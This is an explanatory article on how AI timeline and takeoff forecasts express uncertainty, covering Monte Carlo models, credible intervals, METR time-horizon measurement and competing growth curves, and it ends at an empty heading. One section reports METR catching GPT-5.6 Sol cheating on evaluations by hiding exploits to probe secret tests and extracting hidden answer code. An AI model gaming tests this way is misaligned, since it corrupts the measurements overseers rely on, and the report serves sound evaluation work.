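# Uncertainty in AI timeline and takeoff models: how it is expressed and how it can be judged

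## Timeline and takeoff models, and why there is no past case to test them on

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach stated levels of ability and how quickly they will improve after that. For decades people made these forecasts informally, with vague targets, and nobody tracked their accuracy. Since about 2020 a small number of researchers have built explicit quantitative models that assign probabilities to a range of possible dates. These models now influence expectations in AI companies, governments and research funders, although the central event they forecast has never happened and no accepted theory describes how it would happen.

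### The basic terms

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, for example "an even chance by 2035". The stated level is a *milestone*, and its wording can greatly change the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A recurring milestone in current models is the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it reached when a leading AI company would rather give up its human programmers than its coding AI.

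*Takeoff* is the period of improvement after AI can do most AI research itself. Forecasters express its speed as the time between two milestones. For example, if AC arrived in January 2030 and an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work arrived in January 2032, takeoff on that measure would last two years. The starting milestone varies between forecasters. Tom Davidson, whose model appears below, counted from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, so his figures are not directly comparable with figures that start from AC.

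Timeline and takeoff models also need a quantity that tracks progress towards a milestone. One such quantity is *time horizon*, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes. This means the model succeeds about half the time at software and research tasks that would take a skilled professional that long. It usually finishes much faster than a person would, so the figure doesn't mean that it works unattended for five hours.

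*Uplift* is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a kind of work. A programmer who uses AI to finish two days' work in one has an uplift of 2. *Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company trains a model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using algorithms that need a tenth of the computation an older reference set needed for the same result, the effective compute is 10²⁷.

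### How a model turns guesses into a range of dates

Most of these forecasts come from *Monte Carlo simulation*. The forecaster writes down a probability distribution for each uncertain input. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model with those values and records the date the milestone arrives. It repeats this thousands of times.

A simple model from the AI Futures Project shows the whole procedure with three inputs. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks the gain, uplift minus 1, and assumes that it doubles at a constant pace. If $U_0$ is today's coding uplift, $U_{AC}$ the uplift at AC and $d$ the doubling time, then the wait until AC is

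$$T = d \cdot \log_2 \frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}.$$

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, chose medians of 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the uplift at AC and five months for the doubling time. With these values, the gain must grow 19-fold, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other draws can give very different results, as two made-up examples show. An uplift of 1.3 today and 30 at AC, with a doubling time of seven months, gives about 46 months. An uplift of 3 today and 15 at AC, with a doubling time of three and a half months, gives about 10 months.

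If the computer makes 10,000 such runs, the *median* is the date by which 5,000 of them have reached the milestone. The *10th percentile* is the date by which 1,000 have reached it, and the *90th percentile* is the date by which 9,000 have. The dates usually spread further after the median than before it, because the effects of slow growth and a distant threshold multiply each other. In some models, some runs never reach the milestone. All of these percentiles reflect only the assumptions the forecaster put into the model.

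### The main designs

The oldest family of models uses the human brain as a benchmark. The roboticist Hans Moravec and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and projected when computers would match it. In 1988 Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010, but by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Kurzweil, around 2000, forecast the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Biological Anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead estimated how much computation it would take to *train* a system with human-level abilities. Her model has three parts: a distribution over the training requirement with 2020 algorithms (spread over several brain-based and evolutionary anchors that she weighted by judgement), a steady fall in that requirement as algorithms improve, and a steady rise in the size of the largest training run. The forecast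 date is when the largest training run becomes big enough to meet the requirement. Cotra's median was about 2050.

The weak point is the estimate of how much computation general intelligence requires. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, depending on what one counts, and that the step from matching that computation to general intelligence is an assumption. While training computation grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the forecast by only about 1.4 years. Once growth slows, the same error shifts it much more, and the reviewers say that modest changes in these biological estimates can move the forecast by decades.

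Growth models keep the training requirement but drop the assumption of steady trends. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) borrows the idea from economics that progress in software and hardware depends on how much research goes in, and that each improvement is harder to find than the last. It also lets AI do part of that research before it can do all of it. Davidson's best guess was that automating all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. The model interpolates between those points. As AI automates more tasks, research speeds up, which lets AI automate the next tasks sooner. In his simulations, this feedback shortened the time from 20% to 100% automation by a factor of about 2.5, and he gave even odds that the transition would take less than three years.

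The research organisation Epoch AI built a broader model of this kind, *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It combines a compute-based model of AI development, a framework for automation and a model of the whole economy. In the economic model, investment responds to what AI earns, and firms pay a cost for adjusting quickly. Users can change the parameters in an online sandbox and see the effects on growth, investment and AI development. This makes *GATE* more useful for exploring scenarios than for predicting a date.

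The third family extends a trend in what AI systems already do. METR's own version is the simplest. Time horizons had doubled every six to seven months over the long run, and extending that trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale gave a horizon of one month of human work (167 hours) in 2030. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 and has since revised several times, adds three factors that the straight line omits. Limits on chips, money and staff may slow the growth of inputs, while AI help with research may speed progress up. The horizon trend may also be superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

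The first version of the model used time horizon to set the effective compute that AC requires, then simulated how soon a leading company would reach that level. In August 2026 the group added two other ways of setting that requirement, coding uplift and revenue. For revenue, the forecasters fit the leading AI developer's annual revenue to an index of AI ability and guess what revenue would correspond to AC. After AC the simulation continues into takeoff, which gives most of the weight to what the group calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecasts keep changing. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) covers a round of revisions towards shorter timelines, including the group's own, that followed a new METR report.

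### Which inputs anyone has measured

Some inputs rest on data. Epoch AI tracks the computation used in large training runs, which Sarma and colleagues estimate has grown by a factor of roughly four to six each year since 2010. Companies' revenue and models' benchmark scores are also observable. Time horizons are measured too, but only roughly. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

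Uplift is much harder to estimate. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Estimates for 2026 range from 1.04, the low end of a later METR study, to about 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff. METR thinks its figure is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while the staff survey's figure may well be too high. If the doubling time in the formula above is five months, changing uplift from one of these figures to the other moves the predicted date of AC by more than two and a half years.

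Nobody has measured some of the models' inputs, and these often matter most. One is the time horizon an AC would need. Kokotajlo has wondered whether a month at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years. The gap between those is about ten doublings, or five years at one doubling every six months. How far the horizon trend will bend upwards is just as uncertain. One of the main contributors to METR's time-horizon paper points out that there is little data on this, and that the parameter controlling it in the AI Futures Model can by itself move the forecast for the first AC anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The model's builders say that only some of their parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses, and they let visitors to the model's website substitute their own.

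### The contrast with weather forecasting

A forecast built partly on guesses can still become reliable if something keeps correcting it. Weather forecasts are corrected in two ways. First, air obeys known laws of motion and heat, so a weather model calculates forward from the measured state of the atmosphere, and any equation that breaks those laws is wrong. Second, forecasters can compare each day's forecast with the weather that follows. If a weather service announces a 30% chance of rain on a thousand days and it rains on five hundred of them, anyone can see within a few years that its probabilities were too low, and roughly by how much.

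AI forecasters have no equivalent of the physics. The closest they have are *scaling laws*, which are observed patterns in how a model's error falls as developers add computation and data. These patterns have held over many orders of magnitude, but they predict error on the training task, and nobody has a law that converts that error into the ability to replace a company's programmers. The growth models take their equations for research progress from economics, where the equations summarise the past work of human researchers. Modellers are partly trying to find out whether those equations still hold when AI systems do the research. Two competent modellers can therefore choose different equations, and neither can show that the other's choice violates an established law.

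AC will first arrive only once, if it arrives at all. AI has never taken over its own development before, so nobody can test a takeoff model against past takeoffs. Past data on computation and benchmarks exist, but they come almost entirely from a period in which people did the research. A model can fit that period well and still be wrong about what follows.

Sarma and colleagues make the same contrast with weather forecasting, and add that competing research groups and national agencies have refined weather models over decades. They think AI forecasting is more like early climate projection or pandemic modelling, where the stakes are high and the relevant events are too rare to give regular feedback. The comparison with climate is a little too favourable to AI forecasting, because even early climate modellers could work from known physics, and AI forecasters have no equivalent.

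The reviewers also find that few independent models exist and that single teams or individuals produced most of the influential ones. Outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. No forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely an AI that can do most human work) has resolved, so no forecaster has a track record on AGI. The reviewers suggest that the field may be what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, meaning that practitioners lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone may not settle their disputes. Among the available signals, they rate trends in computation as highly robust and specific predicted dates as low in robustness.

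Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting of that review. Its human authors say that they directed, checked and revised the work, correcting invented citations and overstated claims, and that it is not a systematic review. So its statement that nobody has replicated the main models shows only that a small team found no replications.

The shortage of independent models is easier to confirm, because the models visibly share ideas. Davidson built on Cotra's framework, *GATE* sets its training requirement in much the same way, and the AI Futures Model still uses effective compute. The number of models has grown faster than the number of separate ideas in them. The lack of outside checking has also caused problems. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model had a bug in how it filled in research uplift between present systems and full coding automation,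 and it did not properly account for diminishing returns to research. When the group fixed both and chose a more cautious way of filling in the gap, its median date for full coding automation shifted later by about two years.

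## What a credible interval from these models covers

Forecasters usually publish a range of dates around the median. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for AC from August 2026, which come from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, show how much these ranges can differ:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
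| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The dates from the 10% column to the 90% column form an 80% range. Kokotajlo's covers a little over three years and Lifland's more than forty, although both used the same model. Each chose their own inputs and then adjusted the output by judgement.

### The definition

A *credible interval* is a range that holds an unknown quantity with a stated probability, given a model and the assumptions that go into it. If $T$ is the date of the milestone, $M$ the form of the model and $I$ the distributions the forecaster chose for its inputs, then an 80% credible interval from $a$ to $b$ satisfies

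$$P(a \le T \le b \mid M, I) = 0.8.$$

Many ranges satisfy this. Forecasters normally leave 10% on each side, which makes $a$ and $b$ the 10th and 90th percentiles. If more than a tenth of the runs never reach the milestone, the 90th percentile has no date, so the range has no latest date.

The 80% is conditional on $M$ and $I$, the terms after the bar, so it is the right probability for someone who accepts both. Someone who doubts that uplift grows exponentially has no reason to adopt it. Running the simulation a million times instead of ten thousand won't change that, because extra runs only estimate the percentiles more precisely.

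In textbook Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a prior distribution and revises it with data by a fixed rule. Timeline forecasters mostly do this revision in their heads when they choose the input distributions. An exception came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. They kept the AI Futures Model's existing input distributions and discarded the runs that did not match that figure. The remaining runs approximate the revised distribution.

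In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs would have reached that level, so the revised forecast relies on a small part of the old one. Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen even when a model is sound, but the forecasters suspected an error and started looking for faulty parameters and missing causes. METR's figure is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a value near 1.3 would have been much less unlikely under the August model.

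### Confidence intervals, spreads and adjusted forecasts

A valid procedure for making 95% *confidence intervals* would, if researchers repeated the whole study many times with fresh samples, produce intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time. METR's intervals for time horizon are confidence intervals. METR draws task families at random from its own suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, recomputes the horizon, and repeats. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. That doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that a particular AI's horizon lies inside it, because the calculation ignores everything else METR knows, such as how the AI does on other tests. A main contributor to the time-horizon paper writes, in the METR post on its limits, that he can't tell whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

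Unlike a credible interval, the spread between models' forecasts has no probability attached to it. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The filtered AI Futures Model gave a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. The earliest and latest medians are about 16 months apart, a gap that could widen if another model were added or narrow if one were dropped.

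Finally, an all-things-considered forecast includes what the forecaster believes about the model's faults. Halstead's model gave 70% for AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. The AI Futures Project explains that he thought this overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo instead narrowed his range a little, because three methods of setting the AC requirement had given him similar dates. The table at the start of this section shows these adjusted forecasts, so its ranges partly reflect the forecasters' opinions of their model.

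### The uplift model worked by hand

The AI Futures Project's model has only three parameters, so it is easy to see where the width of an interval comes from. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at AC, with the gain (uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. These gave a wait of about 21 months, which would put AC in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

Changing one input at a time gives:

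| Input changed | Doublings needed | Wait in months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 4.25 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift at AC 32 | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

Most of these alternatives have some basis. Lifland and colleagues derive 3.5 months from Anthropic staff surveys, after correcting for one unusually strong model. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in its later study of developers, and 32 is the median uplift at AC in the full AI Futures Model. Eight months is just a slow case for comparison.

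The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a 60% error in the doubling time produces a 60% error in the wait. The other two inputs enter through a logarithm, which reduces the effect of errors in them. Raising the uplift at AC from 20 to 32 adds less than four months. Errors in present uplift can matter more because the formula uses the gain (uplift minus 1), which can be close to zero. If true uplift is 1.1 instead of 1.2, the gain is half as large and reaching AC takes one more doubling, which adds five months. The same error of 0.1 hardly matters at an uplift of 4.

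### From inputs to an interval

Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to doubling times of 3.5, 5 and 8 months, and equal chances to present uplifts of 1.2, 2 and 4. The uplift at AC stays at 20. If the two uncertain inputs are independent, there are nine equally likely waits, in months:

| Present uplift | Doubling in 3.5 months | Doubling in 5 months | Doubling in 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
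| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

The median is 21 months. Leaving out the shortest and longest waits gives a range of 13 to 34 months, which holds seven of the nine outcomes, or 78% of the probability. A Monte Carlo simulation finds a median and range in the same way, but uses thousands of draws from smooth distributions.

Suppose the forecaster fixes present uplift at 2. Only the middle row remains, and the possible waits run from 15 to 34 months instead of 9 to 53. The forecast looks far more precise, although nobody has learned anything about uplift, so a narrow interval from a simple model is weak evidence that the model is good. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, argues that a complex model may be more accurate but can also overfit, depend too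 much on its assumptions and be hard to understand. That is a fair defence of the simple model, but the widths of the two forecasts are still not comparable, because leaving a factor out of a model in effect gives it a fixed value with no uncertainty.

Fixing inputs can also move the median. The wait isn't a linear function of the inputs, so one run with every input at its median may not give the median of all the runs. In the November update, for example, the median of the research-taste extrapolation shifts by two months, between July and September 2027, depending on whether the forecasters include uncertainty in the parameters.

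Correlation between inputs matters as well. The wait is the doubling time $d$ multiplied by the number of doublings $n$, so on a logarithmic scale

$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln T) = \operatorname{Var}(\ln d) + \operatorname{Var}(\ln n) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(\ln d, \ln n),$$

where $T$ now stands for the wait. If low present uplift always goes with slow doubling, the last term is positive and only three outcomes remain: 53, 21 and 9 months. If low uplift always goes with *fast* doubling, the two errors cancel and the outcomes are 23, 21 and 21 months. The forecaster's opinion of each input, taken singly, is the same in both cases, yet one forecast spans almost four years and the other two months.

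Independent draws are probably wrong here. Suppose the gain from AI coding help was 0.05 two years ago. If it is 0.2 today, it has doubled twice, with a doubling time of 12 months. If it is 3 today, it has doubled nearly six times, with a doubling time of about four months. A higher gain today then implies a shorter doubling time, so a simulation that draws the two separately will produce too narrow a range. A model with 33 parameters has 528 pairs of parameters, too many to judge one by one.

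### When the model itself changes

All of this takes the model's form as given. The three-parameter model keeps the doubling time constant, for example, and a different growth curve could yield a range that barely overlaps the original range. Replacing the whole model can have the same effect. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. That shift is about as large as Kokotajlo's entire 80% range in August 2026.

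Three months after the new model came out, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used new inputs that moved Kokotajlo's median for AC earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A credible interval should allow for changes in inputs, because its distributions describe them. It cannot allow for a change of model unless the forecaster includes the rival model in the calculation or widens the range by judgement.

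### How precisely METR measures time horizon

Some of the uncertainty enters before any forecasting begins. METR gives an AI agent a suite of about 230 tasks, most of them in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a task takes a skilled human, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2026 METR published a note on how much the results depend on choices like this one. The note followed the discovery of a mistake in the fitting procedure. The mistake had made the curves too shallow and recent 50% horizons up to 20% too long.

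The note fits about ten other curves to the same data. Some give every AI's curve the same slope or assume that AIs fail even trivial tasks once in 200 attempts. Others replace the logistic curve with one that falls off differently, or drop the fixed formula and smooth the raw success rates. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. The data barely constrain the curve at the long end, because the suite has no task over 30 hours. To test the effect of the easy failures, the note refits the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results are strictly better than the real ones.

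| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Other curves | Up to 35% shorter |
| Private tasks only | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter |
| Correction for errors in human task times | Roughly 30% shorter, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Different draw of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way |

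About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of METR's estimate of a task's true length. Where METR's researchers had to guess the length, 80% of the guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs. To estimate the correction for this, the author added extra random error to the task times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error.

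Estimates from reasonable alternative analyses mostly stay inside METR's published intervals. This is only weak reassurance, because the intervals are very wide and most of the changes move the estimates in the same direction. Correcting the task times and using only private tasks together lower Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from 12 hours to a little over 5.

The note still ranks the choice of tasks above every analysis choice. An AI tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time and failed about a third every time, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Repeated attempts therefore add little information, and precision depends on the number of different tasks at the relevant length. Few tasks are long enough for strong AIs. When METR enlarged its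 suite in January 2026, it doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, but only to 31, and it had measured human times for 5 of those.

That enlargement raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's new estimate was inside its old interval, and GPT-4's was just below its old interval. Because estimates mostly fell for older AIs and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. For a milestone ten doublings away, this shortens the wait from about 4.5 years to 3.6. An error that multiplied every AI's horizon by the same factor would distort the forecast less, because it wouldn't change the doubling time.

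METR's interval accounts for chance in which tasks of the familiar kind ended up in the suite. It can't account for how horizons differ on other kinds of task, and those differences are much larger. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite for software that is easy to check, and two or three times shorter for typical internal tasks at AI companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that horizons on real work also grow much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. If he is right, a forecaster who applies METR's doubling time to real research has both the wrong starting point and the wrong growth rate, and METR's interval doesn't account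 for either error.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol measurements

A scoring rule can matter more than any of this. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. On one task the AI hid exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the secret tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon under three rules:

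| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval under the standard rule excludes both of the other estimates. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The standard interval doesn't reflect this gap because every resampled calculation applies the same rule.

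None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the AI's ability, since it might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the AI with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval ran to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust and treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

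METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading AIs on software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. A credible interval could reflect this kind of background knowledge, but METR's confidence interval doesn't. A forecaster who simply enters "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" into a timeline model adopts the standard rule without recording it as an assumption.

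### Conditions on a forecast

Many forecasts also hold only under certain conditions, such as the absence of regulation. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The November forecasts likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. These forecasts therefore don't cover cases where governments regulate AI development or companies pause it.

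To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, a reader has to supply two more probabilities. Kokotajlo gives AC a 50% chance by November 2027. Suppose a reader puts 30% on a serious slowdown and thinks that AC would then have only a 10% chance by that date. The reader's overall probability is

$$0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.38.$$

The late end of the range also moves later. Kokotajlo gives a 90% probability by April 2030. If that probability fell to 40% in the case of a slowdown, the overall probability would be 75%, and the reader's 90th percentile would be some way past April 2030.

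The chance of a slowdown may itself depend on how fast AI advances. Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to argue for an urgent pause. If shorter timelines persuade companies or governments to act, the assumption of no slowdown is most likely to fail in the runs with the earliest dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and adds that timelines lengthen if companies or governments limit the pace.

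Before August, the group had not settled whether its forecast dates should allow for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary material implied that they did, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdowns. Part of any difference between an older forecast and a newer one may therefore come from the change in the question.

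## Timeline models that fit the same data but forecast different futures

A Monte Carlo simulation varies the inputs to a model but solves the same equations in every run. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about those equations, that is, about which causes the model should include and how it should connect them. In models built on METR's time horizons, the most important structural choice is the curve used to extrapolate the trend.

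Exponential growth is the simplest option and appears as METR's straight line on a logarithmic scale. A superexponential curve bends upwards from that line, and a curve with a ceiling flattens out below it. Over a few years a gentle bend looks almost straight, so quite different curves can match the same past horizons. The curves diverge as the extrapolation gets longer, and forecasting AC means extrapolating from horizons of hours to horizons that may have to reach years or centuries.

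### A reanalysis of METR's data

In February 2026, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared four growth curves on the same measurements. METR estimates each AI's horizon separately, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The reanalysis estimates the horizons and the growth curve together, using a Bayesian version of a model that educational testers have used since the 1960s.

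Suppose 200 students sit a maths exam with 50 questions. Their percentage marks are a crude measure of ability, because the marks also depend on how hard the questions happened to be. An *item response model* gives each student an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The chance of a correct answer is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}.$$

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Discrimination measures how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. Nearly everyone can multiply 3 by 2, so the examiner learns little from that question, while a short proof separates students well. In the reanalysis, the AIs are the students and METR's tasks are the questions.

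The model connects this to time horizons in two ways. First, a task's expected difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it, and a random term lets tasks of the same length differ. The differences are large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Second, an AI's expected ability depends on its release date, with another random term because AIs released on the same day are not equally able. The growth curve affects only the link between ability and date, so one curve can replace another without changes to the rest of the model.

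With the linear curve, ability rises by the same amount each year, which makes the horizon grow exponentially. The quadratic curve adds steady acceleration. The power law can speed up or slow down, depending on its exponent. The saturating curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. The author calls the choice of a quadratic somewhat arbitrary and gives no particular reason for including the saturating curve, so these four are a sample of the possibilities, not the leading theories.

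### Almost equal fit, very different dates

A curve with more parameters can fit past data more closely without predicting new data any better. Statisticians check for this with *cross-validation*, which means hiding part of the data, fitting the model to the rest, and seeing how much probability the fitted model gave to the hidden results. The reanalysis uses a leave-one-out score, the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. The four curves' scores differ by at most about 6 points, which the author treats as too little to choose between them. Their Brier scores, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), are all 0.067. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

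This kind of test is a rather weak check of the growth curve. It usually hides one result at a time, so the model is still fitted to the same AI's results on every other task. Those results largely determine the AI's estimated ability, whatever the curve implies for its release date. Near-equal scores therefore show that the test failed to separate the four curves, but not that all four describe the trend equally well. Hiding all the results of the newest AIs would be a harder test.

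The curves give these dates for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The 125-year horizon is a requirement for AC that the author took from the AI Futures Project.

| Curve | One month: mean date | 95% credible interval | 125 years: mean date | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
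| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | | Almost never | |

The linear and quadratic curves give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Going from the first horizon to the second takes about 10.6 doublings. The linear curve has a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), so it needs about 46 months. The quadratic curve needs 25 months, an average of 2.4 months per doubling. Each curve's mean date for the 125-year horizon lies outside the other's 95% interval. The author adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known.

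More measurements of the same kind may not soon show which curve is right. The quadratic curve reaches one month (167 working hours) in November 2027, when the linear curve is at roughly 33 hours. This fivefold difference is larger than the error METR (2026) usually reports for a single horizon, which is about a factor of 2 each way. But both values are longer than the longest task in METR's present suite.

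### Why the prior decides

For two curves $M_1$ and $M_2$ and data $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}.$$

If the data are about equally likely under both curves, the middle ratio is close to 1 and the forecaster's odds barely change.

The linear curve gives a 2.5% chance of a 125-year horizon by June 2031, while the quadratic curve's interval suggests about 90%. With those figures, a forecaster who puts 80% on the linear curve and 20% on the quadratic gets 20% overall. Reversing the weights gives about 73%. Neither forecaster has made a statistical mistake, and METR's data give neither of them much reason to change their weights. Anyone who gives the saturating curve more than a 10% chance has no 90th percentile for the date of reaching a 125-year horizon.

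The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The data hardly changed the probability distribution initially assumed for that date. So METR's measurements provide almost no evidence about whether or when horizons will reach infinity, although that possibility strongly affects some published forecasts.

The data make a gradual slowdown look unlikely, at least in the form a power law can represent. That curve could have bent downwards, but the fitted exponent put its growth above exponential. A ceiling some way above present horizons remains possible. This finding also depends on the prior distributions for the parameters inside each curve, which were chosen by AI coding tools. The author thought these priors were reasonable and did not test alternatives, expecting that with so much data the choice would not matter much. That is a fair expectation for the doubling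 time, but the author's own result shows that the singularity date came almost entirely from the prior.

### What the data before 2024 add

Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR has measurements back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected most of the curves to fit this longer record badly, and guessed that the linear curve and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit best. If he is right, the older data would rule out the more dramatic forecasts.

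The author refitted all four curves to the combined data. Their scores were within about 3 points of each other, with Brier scores of 0.064, so the refit did not support Kwa's guess. It did show that growth became faster around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024, a change that a single smooth curve does not fit well. The four curves may score alike on the long record partly because they all miss this change. A straight line that becomes steeper at one point is the obvious alternative. The author considered fitting one but did not, because the programs take a long time to run. The author also prefers to forecast from the newer data alone, which begin at about the time growth became faster.

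The forecast depends on whether the kink is a lasting change. In December 2025 Kokotajlo attributed the speed-up mainly to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, which companies began to scale up heavily in 2024. Once reinforcement learning takes up most of a company's training computation, it can no longer grow faster than the total, so he expected progress to slow towards its long-run average. He also noticed that progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including some with no theoretical reason for superexponential growth. He still thought it plausible, though not likely, that the kink was the start of a climb to infinity.

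### The dates for 80% success

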